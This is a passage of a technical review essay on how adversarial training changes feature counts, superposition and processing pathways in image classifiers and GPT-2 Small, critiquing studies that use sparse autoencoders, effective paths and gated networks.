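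The ResNet-18 results are more relevant to ordinary image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training cut F by up to 50% in the first convolution and the first residual stage, had little effect in the middle of the network, and raised F by up to four times in the last two stages. When the researchers narrowed the network to a quarter of its width, F no longer rose in the late stages and fell less in the early ones. Bereska and colleagues suggest that the network drops some early features because they respond to simple patterns and a small perturbation can easily exploit them. They also suggest that it can safely add late features, which represent objects and their parts.

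Width alone probably doesn't explain the difference between the early and late stages, which differ in both depth and width. The early stages are much narrower, so if width alone determined the change, narrowing them should have made them lose more features, but they lost fewer.

Across four widths, from a quarter of normal to double, the normalised slope rose by 31.0 for each unit increase in the logarithm of the width. This average is weighted by parameters, so the late stages almost entirely determine it. The last stage of a ResNet-18 contains about 75% of the convolution weights and the stage before it about 19%, so losses in the early stages barely affect the average. The reported R² of 0.929 doesn't match the t-statistic of 15.7. In an ordinary regression with four points, that R² would give a t of about 5.1 and a p-value of 0.04, instead of the reported 0.004. The researchers weighted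 the points by their precision, which may explain the mismatch.

A bigger problem is the size of the slopes, which approach 80 at double width. With a budget of 0.3, a slope of 80 would mean F had risen to 25 times its baseline. At normal width, the trend gives a slope of nearly 60, which would put F at about 18 times its baseline. The largest increase Bereska and colleagues describe in any layer is fourfold.

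The numbers would agree if the CIFAR-10 budgets were about a tenth of those listed. Madry and colleagues used a CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, or 0.031. If that were the largest budget, a slope of 60 would mean an average increase to about 2.9 times the baseline. The attack settings would also fit, since ten steps of 2/255 can cover a budget of 8/255 but not one of 0.1. This is a guess, because the paper doesn't mention smaller budgets. Either way, the ResNet-18 slopes shouldn't be compared directly with the MNIST ones.

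The paper is also unclear about what "normal width" means. One list of architectures includes a standard ResNet-18 with 64 initial channels, and another includes a variable-width version with 16 initial channels at a width factor of 1. If the experiments used the second version, even the double-width network was only half as wide as a standard ResNet-18. The relationship between width and slope would still hold within the experiment, but another group would not know which networks to train.

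### Abundance and scarcity

Bereska and colleagues explain both trends by comparing the capacity a task requires with the capacity the network has. In what they call the abundance regime, the task is easy and the network is large, so adversarial training uses the spare capacity to add features that help resist attacks. In the scarcity regime, the task is hard or the network is small, and ordinary classification already uses most of the capacity. The network can then become robust only by dropping features, perhaps keeping those that overlap least.

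Other experiments support parts of this explanation. Madry and colleagues compared a CIFAR-10 network with a version whose layers were ten times as wide. The extra width raised accuracy on clean images from 92.7% to 95.2% with ordinary training and from 79.4% to 87.3% with adversarial training, a gain about three times as large. This fits the idea that robust classification needs more capacity than ordinary classification.

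Elimadi used toy models to demonstrate one way that features could disappear when a network has too few dimensions to represent them separately. Each network compressed 30 strong features and 70 weak ones into 20 dimensions. Adversarial training removed exactly the 70 weak features, even at sparsity levels where ordinary training kept all 100. Elimadi didn't vary the network's width or test a classification task, so the experiment can't show when a network would switch to adding features.

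The explanation is hard to test because the researchers don't define units for task demands or capacity, so they can't calculate in advance the ratio at which a network should switch from one regime to the other. For example, ResNet-18 gained features overall on ten-class CIFAR-10, the hardest task in the study. One could attribute this gain to the network having enough capacity, but one could just as easily have attributed a loss to the task being too hard.

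ResNet-18 also lost features in its early stages and gained them in its late ones. If a single ratio for the whole network determined the regime, every stage should have changed in the same direction. Adversarial training increased the average feature count at normal width but barely changed it at a quarter of that width. The loss of features didn't dominate in any ResNet-18 tested.

The SAE dictionaries had four entries for each channel, so F could not exceed four times the layer's width. For F to quadruple in these late layers, it must have started no higher than the width. By the paper's measure of superposition, F divided by width, the layers were therefore not in superposition before adversarial training. Yet ordinary ResNet-18s are easy to attack, so either the weakness came from other layers or F missed some of the overlap between features.

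Calling the added features "defensive" goes beyond what Bereska and colleagues measured, because they didn't remove those features to see whether the networks became easier to attack. A simpler possible explanation is that adversarial training changed the scale of the activations. They used the same L1 penalty throughout, and their SAE settings don't mention standardising the activations, so larger activations could make the number of features appear to rise, and smaller ones could make it appear to fall. Reporting the average size of the activations, or repeating the counts with standardised activations, would show how much of the change comes from scale.

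Bereska and colleagues suggest training one SAE on activations from both an ordinary network and a robust one. This would show whether the robust network keeps the ordinary network's features and adds variants of them, or replaces them with others, which F alone can't show.

### Counts on clean and attacked images

When the researchers measured a network's features, they attacked it with the same budget they had used in training, such as 0.2. The ordinary network had a training budget of 0, so it faced no attack, and the study has no value of F for an ordinary network under attack.

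The results therefore cannot be compared directly with the near-tripling of active features that Gorton and Lewis found under PGD. It is also unclear whether adversarial training makes a network respond less to a given attack, because both the network and the images change between budgets of 0.1 and 0.3. A rise in F on attacked images could come from the training or from the stronger attack.

A complete experiment would test each of the four networks on clean images and on attacks with each of the three budgets, for 16 combinations. Bereska and colleagues measured seven of them. Testing the other nine would require more attacks and SAE measurements, but no more classifier training.

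Where they measured both clean and attacked images, the gap between the two feature counts varied unpredictably, from negligible to substantial, and they list this among the patterns they can't explain. If attacked images regularly activated a large extra set of features, the gap would probably be more consistent, at least among networks of the same kind.

However, the gaps aren't enough to determine whether attacked images take a separate pathway. Clean and attacked images can have similar feature counts while using different features, and a substantial gap can appear even when both use the same features, because F also rises when the activation is spread more evenly among them. The number of features that the clean and attacked images had in common would be more informative, but Bereska and colleagues don't report it.

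A further difficulty with robust networks is that many attacks on them fail, so the attacked images include some that the network still labels correctly. For those images, a separate pathway has no wrong answer to produce. Analyzing successful and failed attacks separately might explain some of the variation in the gap, since the share of successful attacks probably differed between tasks and widths.

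Even a reliable fall in the number of features wouldn't show that the network uses a smaller pathway. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, compared ordinary and robust versions of the language model GPT-2 Small on choosing the right name to complete a sentence. The robust version had 26% fewer active SAE features at the relevant words, but reproducing 70% of its behaviour took 1,000 of the network's internal connections, compared with 512 for the ordinary version. Reproducing 95% took 2,000 connections for the robust version and 16,000 for the ordinary one.

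### Complex tasks and complex images

Adding classes makes a task harder without making the individual images more complicated. A photograph of one bird against the sky is equally simple in a two-class task and a thousand-class task. The number of classes is therefore more likely to affect how many features the network uses across a whole dataset than how many a single image activates.

F covers the whole dataset, while L0 is an average per input, so a higher F on a harder task could mean only that the dataset contains more kinds of image. Suppose each class activates ten features of its own, all equally strongly. Every image then activates ten features, so L0 is 10 for any number of classes, but F is 20 for a dataset with two classes and 100 for one with ten.

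If Bereska and colleagues made their two-class tasks by leaving out images, they changed the variety of the images as well as the number of labels. They may also have had less data for the SAEs. They report collecting 10,000 test samples, but each of the three test sets has only 10,000 images, so two classes would supply about 2,000. A cleaner experiment would keep all the images and change only the labels, so that any difference between the networks came from the task. For example, one network could identify each MNIST digit while another decided only whether the digit was odd or even.

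The comparison between MNIST and Fashion-MNIST has a similar problem. Clothes are harder to classify than digits, but their images also contain more texture and shades of grey. The lower slopes on Fashion-MNIST, if they are real, could come from either difference.

Two SAE designs from 2026 make it easier to study the complexity of individual images because they set the number of active features separately for each image. In *SoftSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026), a small extra network predicts from the activation how many features it needs, and the SAE keeps that many of its strongest features. During training, a penalty applies when the average prediction exceeds a target, so the SAE has to use fewer features on some images to use more on others.

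Stępień and colleagues tested this design on the vectors that CLIP produces for ImageNet photographs. The images with the lowest predicted counts mostly showed a single object against a plain background, and many were of birds. The images with the highest counts mostly contained text or several objects. The evidence is mainly examples from these two extremes. The researchers don't compare the predictions with human ratings of complexity or with the number of labelled objects in each image, so it isn't clear how well the count works for the many images in between.

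They also took images with high counts and removed some of the content. Covering parts with black rectangles lowered the predicted count, but blurring, cropping or filling the area to match the background lowered it more. The researchers conclude that the SAE partly treats the rectangles' sharp edges as information. An adversarial perturbation might raise the count for a similar reason, by adding fine patterns without adding any object. They didn't test attacked images, but their SAE could show such a rise, whereas a TopK SAE couldn't because its number of active features is fixed.

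The experimenter still controls the average number of active features in SoftSAE. The average was 62.6 with a target of 60 and 268.3 with a target of 260. SoftSAE can therefore be used to rank images by how many features they need, but not to determine the correct number for an image.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention*, avoid setting a target. Their SAE gives each dictionary feature a score for how well it matches the activation. It then subtracts a threshold τ from every score and sets negative results to zero:

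output for feature i = max(scoreᵢ − τ, 0)

The SAE computes τ separately for each input so that the outputs add up to 1. If the scores are 2.0, 0.5 and 0.3, τ is 1 and only the first feature stays active. If they are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8, τ is about 0.57 and all three stay active. An image that matches one feature far better than the rest therefore activates fewer features than one that matches several about equally. In the researchers' illustration, a simple image activates two features and a complex one activates six. The average over ImageNet was 24 active features per image.

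This number also depends on the SAE's design, because the rule is sensitive to the scale of the scores. If the scores of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8 all become ten times as large, τ becomes 9 and only one feature stays active. Larger activations therefore tend to reduce the count in this SAE but increase it in a ReLU SAE with a fixed threshold. If an attack scaled up all of a layer's activations without changing their direction, the count could fall in this SAE and rise in the ReLU SAE.

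## Whether training against attacks leaves fewer features

Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training can either raise or lower the number of features, but Gorton and Lewis conclude that it reduces superposition, in both toy models and ImageNet classifiers. They argue that overlap between features that rarely occur together adds little to the loss in ordinary training, but adds a lot when an attacker activates those features at the same time. They describe this as a shift from minimising average interference to minimising the worst case, and offer it as an intuition rather than a derivation.

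Training a network against attacks could make it drop some of its features, or keep them all but arrange them with less overlap. Counting the features would detect only the first change.

### Toy models trained against attacks

Gorton and Lewis retrained their toy models, which compress 100 features into 20 hidden units. Half of the loss came from clean inputs and half from inputs attacked with perturbations of up to 10% of the input's Euclidean length. At a given sparsity, the robust models had fewer features per dimension than the ordinary ones and were less vulnerable. In one pair of models they examined closely, the average interference between features was about twice as large in the ordinary model as in the robust one. Attacks on the robust model activated about as few features as clean inputs did.

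Having fewer features per dimension doesn't fully explain the robustness, because robust models were often harder to attack than their level of superposition would suggest. Their features could also be arranged in ways that are harder to attack, although the arrangements that Gorton and Lewis plotted for robust and ordinary models looked much alike.

The measure of features per dimension could also fall even if the model lost no features. Gorton and Lewis add up the squared weights and divide by the number of hidden units, which gives the correct count per dimension if every learned feature has a vector of length one. Suppose adversarial training kept all 100 features in a model with 20 hidden units but shortened each vector to 0.9. The measure would fall from 5 to 4.05, as if 19 features had disappeared. Shorter vectors would also reduce the dot products that measure interference.

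Elimadi deals with this problem by counting the features in toy models that have the same dimensions and the same mixture of clean and attacked inputs. A feature counts as dropped only if its vector is shorter than 0.01, so mild shrinkage doesn't affect the count. When all 100 features were equally strong, adversarial training removed more of them than ordinary training did at each of four sparsity levels between 78% and 90%.

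However, Elimadi chose those sparsity levels because adversarial training consistently removed more features there. At a sparsity of 98% or more, models kept all 100 features with or without adversarial training. Image classifiers may be closer to this higher sparsity. In the last stage of ResNet-18, a clean image activates 126 SAE features on average, so 97% to 99% of the dictionary is inactive, depending on its size.

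The neater result, in which adversarial training removed exactly the 70 weak features, largely follows from how Elimadi built the data. The strong features were 30 times as strong as the weak ones. The attack budget was 10% of the average input's length, which depends almost entirely on the strong features. At 90% sparsity, the budget was about 0.9, while a weak feature never exceeded 0.2. The attacker could therefore erase any weak feature, or fake one at several times its normal strength. The experiment shows one way features can disappear, but the features of photographs may not divide so clearly into strong and weak.

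### Reconstruction error in robust ResNet-18s

For real classifiers, Gorton and Lewis used SAE reconstruction error as a stand-in for superposition. They trained TopK SAEs, with k set to 8, 16 and 32, on the activations of their ordinary ResNet-18 and the three robust ones. At each value of k, the error was lower for the more robust networks.

Gorton and Lewis give several reasons why superposition should raise the error. A dictionary of fixed size has more to learn when a layer has more features. More features are also likely to be active on each image, but a TopK SAE can use only k of them. When the feature directions are densely packed, the SAE may mistake one strong feature for others or leave out weak ones. They compared networks with the same architecture and standardised the activations, so layer width and overall scale can't easily explain the difference. They write that they have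 no other hypothesis for what could lower the error, and that predicting a surprising result counts in favour of theirs even if someone later finds another explanation.

Alternatively, robust networks may activate fewer features on each image, which can happen without any change in overlap. Suppose a layer's features are all perpendicular, so there is no superposition, and each image activates 40 of them equally strongly. An SAE with k set to 32 can rebuild 32 of them, which leaves an error of 20%. If adversarial training cut the number of active features to 36 and kept them all perpendicular, the error would fall to 11%. The error would also fall if 40 features stayed active but a few became much stronger than the rest.

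Alternatively, the activations of robust networks may vary along fewer directions. *On the Effect of Low-Rank Weights on Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that adversarial training produces sparse, low-rank weights. A low-rank weight matrix confines a layer's output to a few directions. *Robustness via Deep Low-Rank Representations* (2018) points out that low-rank activations are sparse in a suitable basis. In a ResNet from that study, about 10 directions explained almost all the variation after the fourth block, compared with more than 1,000 before it.

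An SAE with k set to 32 could reconstruct activations like those after the fourth block almost perfectly, no matter how many features the network had packed into the 10 directions. Packing the same features into fewer directions would make them overlap more but would also make the activations easier to reconstruct, so reconstruction error could fall as superposition rose.

A researcher could check for this by generating random vectors with the same covariance as each network's activations and training SAEs on them. The random vectors would preserve the main directions of variation but not the sparse features. If the error fell as much for the random vectors as for the real activations, the drop would be weak evidence about features.

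### Feature purification

Five years before Gorton and Lewis's experiments, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, had proposed that adversarial training cleans up a network's features instead of removing them. They studied a small network with one hidden layer, whose inputs are sparse combinations of perpendicular building blocks. They proved that ordinary training gives many of the neurons weights of roughly this form:

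w ≈ one building block + a small amount of all the others

The second part, called a dense mixture, builds up because each gradient descent step adds a little of the direction that correlates with the label on average, and that direction contains every building block.

Suppose a neuron has a weight of 1 on its own block and 0.002 on each of 10,000 other blocks. An image of length 1 might contain 25 of the other blocks, each with a strength of 0.2 and a random sign. The small weights then typically change the neuron's sum by about 0.002. A perturbation only a tenth as long as the image, spread evenly over all 10,000 blocks, can change the sum by 0.02. Other neurons have similar small weights, so the same perturbation shifts many of them at once. Adversarial training removes these weights because it adds inputs on which they have a large effect, whereas ordinary training leaves them in place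 because they have little effect on ordinary images.

In this theory, a network can be vulnerable even when the data have no more features than dimensions. Allen-Zhu and Li attribute the mixture of features in each neuron to gradient descent, not to correlations between features. They also predict a different effect of adversarial training, in which each neuron keeps its main feature and loses the small additions. This would reduce interference but leave the number of features unchanged.

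They tested this on ResNet-34s trained on CIFAR-10. For most neurons in the layers they examined, the cosine similarity between the weights before and after adversarial training was about 0.8 or more, although accuracy under attack rose from 0% to over 42%. But they stopped adversarial training once accuracy reached a target, because longer training could have changed individual neurons much more, so the high similarity partly reflects that choice.

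Allen-Zhu and Li also ran a sparse-reconstruction test that resembles the later SAE measurement. They rebuilt 100 CIFAR-10 images as weighted sums of a network's own filters, with an L1 penalty to limit how many filters each image used. Reconstructions with filters from ordinary networks were sparse, and those with filters from robust networks were even sparser. In examples from a robust AlexNet, an older image classifier, the reconstructions used about 4% of the available coefficients or less.

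When adversarial perturbations were reconstructed from the robust filters, those made against ordinary networks needed more filters than those made against robust networks. The theory predicts this difference if attacks on ordinary networks exploit dense mixtures.

The ordinary and robust networks in each comparison had the same number of filters, so the sparser reconstructions must have come from a change in the filters themselves. Gorton and Lewis reconstructed activations instead of images, so their test can't establish why the error fell. Purification is a plausible reason, because an SAE can reconstruct an activation more accurately when the activation contains fewer small traces of other features. That would be a reduction in interference, but not in the number of features.

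### Training further from the same starting network

In two studies from 2026, researchers fine-tuned a trained network in different ways and compared the results using SAEs. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* used blurred or noisy photographs, not perturbations optimised to fool the network. There were 10,000 photographs for each of three severities of blur and three of noise. Training on either type of corruption made little or no difference to accuracy on the other.

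The researchers interpret the nearly unchanged similarity between SAE codes for clean and blurred images as a sign that the network's representations didn't change fundamentally. They don't report feature counts, and similarity doesn't measure the number of features. If a network lost the same half of its features for both clean and blurred images, the two codes could remain just as similar. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether the number of features fell.

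Elimadi did count features in the other study, an experiment on the language model GPT-2 Small. Elimadi trained copies of the model on the same billion tokens of text in the same order, one normally and six against attacks of varying strength that changed the vectors representing words. The most robust copy was 99.4% accurate on the name-completion task and the ordinary one 99.6%, so a loss of ability on this task can't explain the differences inside the networks.

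On this task, 1,196 SAE features were active at the relevant words in at least one prompt in the robust network, compared with 1,612 in the ordinary one. SAEs trained from two other random seeds gave similar results. The robust network seems to have reused the same features across more prompts. The lower total doesn't mean that it used fewer features at a time, because the SAEs were designed to use about 32 features per token in both networks.

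The SAE for the most robust network also had 2.65% less reconstruction error, but a lower error is an unreliable sign of fewer active features, at least in this model. At the smallest attack budget, Elimadi trained one copy with attacked text making up 20% of the loss and another with 50%. The 50% copy had fewer active features (1,370 against 1,483) but a higher error (1.143 against 1.132). The same happened at the two larger budgets.

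Elimadi also measured how quickly the variation in the activations declines from the main directions to the minor ones, and found that it declined faster in the more robust networks. Because this measurement doesn't use an SAE, Elimadi takes it as confirmation that these networks' representations are simpler. One would also expect the faster decline if SAE error fell because the activations varied along fewer directions. The measurement can't distinguish that explanation from a reduction in superposition. Bereska and colleagues point out that the covariance of N neurons has at most N independent directions, so it can't reveal more than N features.

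The robust network needed more connections than the ordinary one to reproduce 70% of the original behaviour, but far fewer to reproduce 95%. To measure this, Elimadi ranked the model's 32,491 internal connections by estimated importance, kept the top ones and gave the rest values from a sentence with the names swapped. Both networks needed 1,000 connections to reproduce 85%. To reproduce 90%, the robust network still needed 1,000, while the ordinary one needed 4,000.

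This fourfold difference comes from a small gap in performance. With 1,000 connections, the robust circuit reproduced 91% of the behaviour and the ordinary circuit 87%, and the ordinary circuit then improved very slowly. The robust circuit also improved unevenly, reproducing 97% with 2,000 connections but only 92% with 4,000. Still, all six robust copies needed fewer connections than the ordinary one to reach 90% and to reach 95%, as did a robust network trained on a different collection of text.

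### Whether the results for image classifiers conflict

Bereska and colleagues found a rise in F in the late stages of robust ResNet-18s, while Gorton and Lewis found lower reconstruction error. Both could be true of the same network, though they seem to contradict each other, because the error of a TopK SAE depends partly on how many features each image needs, which F doesn't measure.

In the earlier example of a layer with perpendicular features, each image activates 40 features, and an SAE limited to 32 has an error of 20%. If the layer has 100 features and uses them equally across the dataset, F is 100. If adversarial training increased the number of features to 400 but each image then activated only 30, F would rise to 400 and the error would fall to zero.

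The networks and attacks also differed. Gorton and Lewis used classifiers with 1,000 ImageNet classes, while Bereska and colleagues used the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Bereska and colleagues propose that hard tasks leave a network with no room for extra features. If so, the ImageNet networks would be more likely to lose features. The attacks used to train the ImageNet networks had a Euclidean budget of at most 5, which changes each pixel value by about 0.013 if spread evenly over the image. The smallest non-zero budget Bereska and colleagues list allows a change of 0.1 to every value.

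The two groups may also have differed in what they counted as separate features. *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs* (2022) suggests that robust networks might contain more redundancy, since repeating a signal protects it from noise. It tests this by grouping channels with very similar outputs and counting each group once. If adversarial training replaced several fragile features with near-copies of a reliable one, the network would represent fewer distinct properties. An SAE might merge the copies into one feature or give each its own entry, depending on their similarity and its dictionary size. F could therefore rise while the number of distinct properties fell.

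### A measurement that could settle the question

The most informative measurement would compare F in ordinary and robust versions of the same ResNet-18s at equal reconstruction error, using a joint SAE of the kind that Bereska and colleagues propose. In one design, each feature has a single activation for an image but a separate dictionary vector for each network, so a feature that one network lacks has a vector close to zero in that network. For each network, the researcher would add features to the reconstruction of each image, strongest first, until the error fell to a fixed level. The researcher would then calculate F from those features, multiplying each feature's activation by the length of its vector in that network.

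Holding the error constant ensures that a network doesn't look simpler just because the SAE missed more of its features. The average number of features used per image would show whether a change in F reflected greater variety across the dataset or more features on each image. The researcher could also measure the angles between the dictionary vectors for each network to see whether features overlap less after adversarial training.

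The comparison would need both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, with separate results for each stage. Each robust network could start from the weights of an ordinary one, while a copy of the ordinary network received the same amount of further ordinary training as a control. Allen-Zhu and Li's results suggest that starting from ordinary weights wouldn't make the networks less robust. With a max-norm budget of 8/255, their ResNet-34 reached 46.0% accuracy under attack starting from ordinary weights and 45.7% starting from random ones.

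If F fell at every stage on both datasets, the prediction from toy models would hold for these classifiers. If F stayed the same while the vectors moved further apart, purification would be the better description. A rise in F in the late stages would confirm Bereska and colleagues' result and show that the lower error in Gorton and Lewis's SAEs doesn't imply fewer features.

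## From active features to processing pathways

Even a perfect list of active features leaves out how one feature affects another. Suppose an attack activates a fur feature in one layer and a cat feature in the next. The fur feature may have activated the cat feature, or the perturbation may have activated them separately. To describe a pathway, a researcher also has to identify the connections between layers and provide evidence that the network's decision depended on them.

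### Connections between features

Researchers can estimate a connection from a gradient. If feature i has activation zᵢ and feature j in a later layer has activation zⱼ, then

influence of i on j ≈ zᵢ · ∂zⱼ/∂zᵢ

Replacing zⱼ with a class score gives the feature's contribution to that class. A feature with an activation of 5 and a derivative of 0.01 contributes 0.05, while a less active feature with an activation of 0.5 and a derivative of 2 contributes 1, twenty times as much. Drawing an arrow for every large influence produces a graph of features.

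*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes such graphs as hypotheses about the computation. The nodes come from an SAE, so another SAE might give a different graph, and the estimate is only accurate for small changes. An attacked image's graph also omits features that the attack switched off. For example, if a perturbation deactivates a dog feature, that feature is missing from the graph even if its loss caused the wrong label. The researcher would have to draw the clean image's graph as well.

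An active feature can also matter very little. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained an SAE on the last stage of an aircraft classifier. Blurring the parts of the image where selected features were active weakened the classifier's evidence more than blurring random parts. Suppressing the features themselves had a much smaller effect and changed none of the final predictions. The features marked regions that the classifier used, but its decisions didn't depend on those features alone.

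### Effective paths

Researchers traced pathways through neurons and synapses (individual connections) years before they had SAEs for image classifiers. One early method added an adjustable gate to every channel and retrained the gates for each image, which took about 106 seconds per image on AlexNet. In *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction*, Qiu and colleagues replaced the gates with a rule that needs no retraining and takes 1.4 seconds.

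The rule starts from the output neuron of the predicted class. Each input to that neuron contributes its own value multiplied by a weight. The rule keeps the smallest set K of inputs that together supply at least a share θ of the neuron's value n:

Σ nₖwₖ ≥ θn, summed over the inputs k in K

It then repeats this for each input it kept, layer by layer, back to the pixels. Qiu and colleagues set θ to 0.5. If a neuron has a value of 10 and its inputs contribute 4, 3, 2, 2, 1 and −2, the rule keeps only the first two, which add up to 7.

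The input that contributes −2 would never enter the path, because including it only makes the target harder to reach. An effective path therefore includes what supported the predicted class but not what suppressed its competitors. If an attack works mainly by suppressing the correct class, the path may show little of how the attack did this.

Qiu and colleagues merged these paths by class, as *Ptolemy* later did, and also merged the paths of the whole training set into one overall path. This path contained 13.8% of the synapses in LeNet-5, a small network for digits, 17.2% in VGG-16, 20.5% in AlexNet, 22.2% in ResNet-50 and 41.7% in Inception-v4. They also report that accuracy fell as soon as they began to deactivate parts of the path. They give no figures and mention no comparison with deactivating other synapses, so the result is weak evidence that the rule picks out the right synapses.

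In LeNet, the paths of two digits had an average Jaccard overlap of about 0.5. The digit 1 overlapped least with the others, at about 0.35, and the digits 5 and 8 overlapped most, at 0.6. Qiu and colleagues call this "path specialization". The paths differ enough to tell classes apart, but two paths of equal size with an overlap of 0.5 still share two thirds of their synapses.

One way to look for attacks is to calculate what share of the synapses in an image's path also belong to the path of its predicted class. In LeNet, this similarity was almost always 1 for clean test images and mostly below 1 for attacked ones. It fell most where the convolutional layers meet the fully connected ones in AlexNet, and in the last several layers of ResNet-50.

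They also traced a second path from the class with the second-highest score. On this path, the attacked images had the higher similarity, because their second-highest-scoring class was often the original, correct one. The attack had changed the top class without removing the support for the original one.

A detector that combined both similarities was good at telling attacked images from clean ones. Its AUC is the chance that it ranks a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. For untargeted attacks, the AUC was 0.92 to 0.95 on LeNet and mostly 0.85 to 0.89 on AlexNet and ResNet-50. On AlexNet, using only the last three layers worked about as well as using all of them.

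However, the detector also flagged 93.85% of randomly generated images on LeNet. A low similarity therefore shows that an image's path is unusual for its predicted class, which can happen without any attack. Clean photographs that the network misclassifies would make a good control. If their paths are just as unusual, the detector responds to mistakes in general. Qiu and colleagues don't report this comparison.

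### Whether attacked images join the target's pathway

A path that is unusual for its predicted class could still be moving towards that class's usual path. In *Understanding the Role of Pathways in a Deep Neural Network*, Lyu, Pang and Wang (2024) tracked this movement through VGG-16. They traced each pixel's influence forward through the filters, stopping wherever a ReLU or pooling step had blocked the signal. For each layer, they recorded the share of the image's area that fed most strongly into each channel. This gives 5,696 numbers per image over 18 layers.

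In their example, an FGSM attack makes the network classify a CIFAR-10 deer as an aeroplane. From layer to layer, the attacked deer's main pathways move away from those of the original deer and towards those of a real aeroplane. They never fully match the aeroplane's pathways, and in deep layers the network still uses different channels for the attacked deer and the aeroplane.

The measurements on 400 sets of images don't show the same drift. Each set had an original image, its attacked copy and a real image of the class that the network wrongly chose. The attacked copies were clearly farther from the real target images than the originals were, although they should have been closer if attacks moved images towards the target class. Lyu and colleagues combine all the layers into one distance, which could hide a move towards the target in late layers if the image moved away from it in early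 ones. They also add 1 to every filter weight in the calculation, so the recorded strengths are not the amounts that each pixel contributed. The drift has therefore been observed for only one deer, and separate distances for each layer would show whether it is typical.

Five years earlier, Gebhart, Schrater and Hylton (2019) argued in *Characterizing the Shape of Activation Space in Deep Neural Networks* that attacks don't activate the target's structure at all. They measured each connection's strength by the size of its contribution, |w · h|, where w is the connection's weight and h is the value of the neuron it comes from. Unlike an effective path, this measure includes connections that suppress the next neuron. Using a technique called persistent homology, they added the connections to an empty graph from strongest to weakest and recorded when separate groups of neurons formed and merged.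 Groups that stayed separate over a wide range of strengths counted for more.

Gebhart and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the graphs of clean images and tested it on the graphs of attacked ones. The networks had misclassified every attacked image, but the classifier identified the original class of 70% to 83% of them, depending on the network and dataset. The graphs of the attacked images kept most of the original images' structure.

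Gebhart and colleagues also listed the connections that appeared in an attacked image's graph but not in the original's. They found no match between these new connections and the graphs of clean images from the target class. A match would be expected if the attack had activated the target's structure. They conclude that a perturbation alters the structure that the original image already activates, and that these alterations grow in later layers and produce a wrong answer. In each network, at least 80% of attacked images had graphs with more connections than the originals' graphs, which resembles the rise in L0 in ResNet-18.

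This comparison has the same weakness as the one on VGG-16, because it covers the whole network at once. Fewer than 1% of the connections in Gebhart and colleagues' MNIST networks lead directly to the class scores, judging by the reported layer sizes. An attacked image's graph could therefore stay mostly the same and still match the target's pattern near the output. The attacks were also very small, with a PGD budget of 0.001, and an image that barely crosses the boundary between two classes is unlikely to resemble a typical member of the second class.

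### Networks with explicit gates

Both studies had to infer pathways from a network in which the same weights determine which neurons are active and what values they pass on. *Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability* (Rao, Lakshminarayanan and Rajkumar, 2025) used a design that separates these two functions.

A ReLU acts like a gate, since it either passes a number on unchanged or blocks it. A path runs from one pixel through one neuron per layer to the output, and it contributes only if all its gates are open. If we ignore constant terms, the output of an ordinary ReLU network is a sum over all such paths:

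output = Σₚ xₚ Gₚ Wₚ

Here xₚ is the pixel where path p starts, Gₚ is 1 if all the gates on the path are open and 0 otherwise, and Wₚ is the product of the weights along it. In a deep linearly gated network, one half receives the image and only sets the gates. The other half receives the same input for every image and computes the answer through those gates. An attack can therefore change the answer only by opening or closing gates. The half that sets the gates is linear, so each gate is open on one side of a flat boundary in the space of images.

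Rao and colleagues trained ordinary and robust versions on pairs of MNIST digits. They measured how many open paths two images share, weighted by the pixels where the paths start. The table below, calculated from their totals, shows how much images overlap with clean images of the other digit, relative to clean images of their own. A value above 1 means the images share more with the other digit.

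| Digits | Ordinary network, clean | Ordinary network, attacked | Robust network, clean | Robust network, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 8 | 0.15 | 1.6 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| 1 and 7 | 0.008 | 0.76 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| 0 and 6 | 0.01 | 1.1 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 1 and 5 | 0.007 | 91 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| 3 and 9 | 0.08 | 4.0 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| 2 and 9 | 0.06 | 11 | 0.12 | 0.20 |

In the ordinary networks, attacked images shared more open paths with the other digit than with their own in five of the six tasks. Gebhart and colleagues didn't find this adoption of the target's structure. The difference in attack budgets may explain the disagreement. Rao and colleagues used a budget of 0.3, which is 300 times that of Gebhart and colleagues and can move an image well into the other class's region. Their tasks also had only two classes, so a misclassified image could only be assigned to the other digit.

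In the robust networks, attacked images still shared more paths with their own digit. Fewer gates changed under attack, because most images lay farther from the boundaries where gates switch. Some attacks on these networks presumably also failed, which would lower the averages.

In Rao and colleagues' experiments, the gates for clean images of different digits overlapped more in the adversarially trained network than in the ordinary one. This was true in all six tasks and in convolutional versions trained on all ten digits, and it doesn't support their conclusion that adversarial training gives classes more diverse pathways. However, the attack increased the overlap less in the adversarially trained network. For 0 and 1, the overlap rose from 66.2% to 70.2% in that network and from 59.7% to 78.1% in the ordinary one.

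The convolutional comparison measures how much attacked images of 0 resemble attacked images of 1. This resemblance could increase because each digit's images took on the other's gates or because the attack opened the same extra gates in both, and the comparison doesn't distinguish between the two. The second possibility would be a hint of a pathway for attacked images. Rao and colleagues generated images to match the gates that were usually open for attacked images but not for clean images, and the generated images didn't look like any digit. Random noise might open the same gates, though, and they don't report testing this.

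### Removing parts and restoring clean values

Ablation tests whether a decision depends on a pathway by setting part of the network to zero or to a typical value and running the network again. In their robust networks, Rao and colleagues closed the gates that lay farthest from most images, and accuracy fell on both attacked and clean images. Those gates supported robustness, but the networks also needed them to classify clean images.

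Researchers can also keep a candidate pathway and replace everything else. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) calls a circuit faithful if the network still performs the task when only the circuit's connections carry values from the real image. The other connections carry values from a copy of the image in which software has painted over the object. In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, fewer than 10% of the connections were enough to recognise a given class almost perfectly.

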